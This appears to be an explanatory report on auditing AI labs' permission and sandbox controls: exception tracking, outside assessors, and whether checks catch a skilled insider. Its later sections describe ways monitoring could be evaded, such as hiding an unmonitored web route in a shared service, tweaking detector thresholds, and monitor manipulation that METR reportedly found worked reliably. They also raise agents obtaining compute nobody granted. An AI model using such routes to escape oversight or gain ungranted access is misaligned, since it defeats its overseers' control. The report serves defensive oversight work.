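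Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission and sandbox exceptions, an easy way to notice this drift. If a lab had 40 exceptions in January and 90 in June, and half of the 90 were more than three months old, people could see a problem without proving that any single exception was improper. They propose that labs publish only the totals and give auditors the details in confidence.

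The study came out in June, before the summer's incidents were public, and some of the hazards it lists resemble what happened, such as warnings at OpenAI not reaching the people who needed them. But any long list of hazards will match something, and the study doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Its FRAM analysis also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent or employee who deliberately avoids the controls. The study may mainly help a lab make a better-informed choice of which 500 changes to check closely.

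### Outside assessors with an employee's access

People who design a lab's controls may share its blind spots, so there is a case for outside review. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, propose giving independent assessors access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. This could include the records of permission changes, which show how staff request, approve and review each increase. Assessors could compare these records with what agents can reach, and test whether an agent could obtain computing power that nobody had granted it.

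When the paper came out in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no assessment of this kind that had covered security controls and permissions. METR's exercise at Anthropic had tested monitoring, and its later visit to OpenAI with Redwood Research had examined the agents' behaviour. The OpenAI visit lasted six days instead of the planned two, and the AI analysis of the records cost about $400,000. The assessors still couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

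OpenAI has since begun a broader trial. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors and lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Permission records could fall under safeguards, but the description doesn't mention them separately. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This investigation too is mainly about past incidents, though it could turn up evidence about who had left which connections open.

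Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to outside assessment of permissions than of most subjects. A list of firewall rules and sandbox settings would be useful to an attacker, and Charnock and colleagues expect labs to hesitate to show it even to outside assessors working on site. Assessors may also overhear research plans or learn things that the lab would have to disclose in court. In one US case, a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid these legal risks by refusing them.

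A lab can reduce most of these risks by keeping assessors on its own premises and devices, giving them read-only access, and logging what they open. Charnock and colleagues would also let the lab redact sensitive details, but not unfavourable findings. These precautions also protect the lab from mistakes by the assessors, who are insiders if they have an employee's access.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because labs change their systems so often. They also list unannounced visits as an option. A lab that knows the date of an inspection can close old exceptions the week before and reopen them the week after, although the permission-change records should show this.

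### Would any of this find a skilled insider?

Suppose an infrastructure engineer secretly wants to give an agent unmonitored internet access. Adding a firewall rule would set off an alert, and the nightly comparison would show that no one had approved it. But the engineer could add a small web-fetching function to a shared service and describe it as a convenience for another team. The agent's permissions wouldn't change, computing use would barely change, and a live test would find the route only if it called that function. If someone did find the route, the engineer could claim it was a mistake.

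The closest thing to a real test is METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which one staff member found several ways around part of the monitoring. Simple attempts to manipulate the monitors worked reliably, even when METR had warned the monitors about the attack. METR called the flaw that let agent traffic go unmonitored "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Many engineers at Anthropic have that knowledge. The tester had no reason to fear dismissal, so they may have been bolder than a real insider, but they had much less time than an employee who has worked there for years.

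A skilled insider could therefore probably have evaded at least that part of the defences in March 2026. It is unknown how many such insiders would evade a lab's combined checks today, because the public record has no confirmed malicious cases from which to calculate a catch rate.

Several checks, like several reviewers, add less protection when they can all fail at once. An engineer who knows how the checks work can design a change that gets past all of them. That is harder if different teams run the checks and keep some details to themselves.

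A lab could measure its defences by asking a trusted engineer to make improper changes in secret, under close supervision, and recording how many the other teams find and how quickly. The engineer would have to try subtle changes as well as obvious ones, or the results would overstate how well the defences work.

Someone who maintains the detection system is the hardest person to catch, because they can adjust a threshold or add an exemption before expanding an agent's permissions. Alerts about changes to the detector's settings should go to people outside that team. Assessors could also pick twenty agents without warning, find out for themselves what each can access, and ask to see the approvals. A maintainer could not prepare for that check as easily as for an alert whose rules they wrote.
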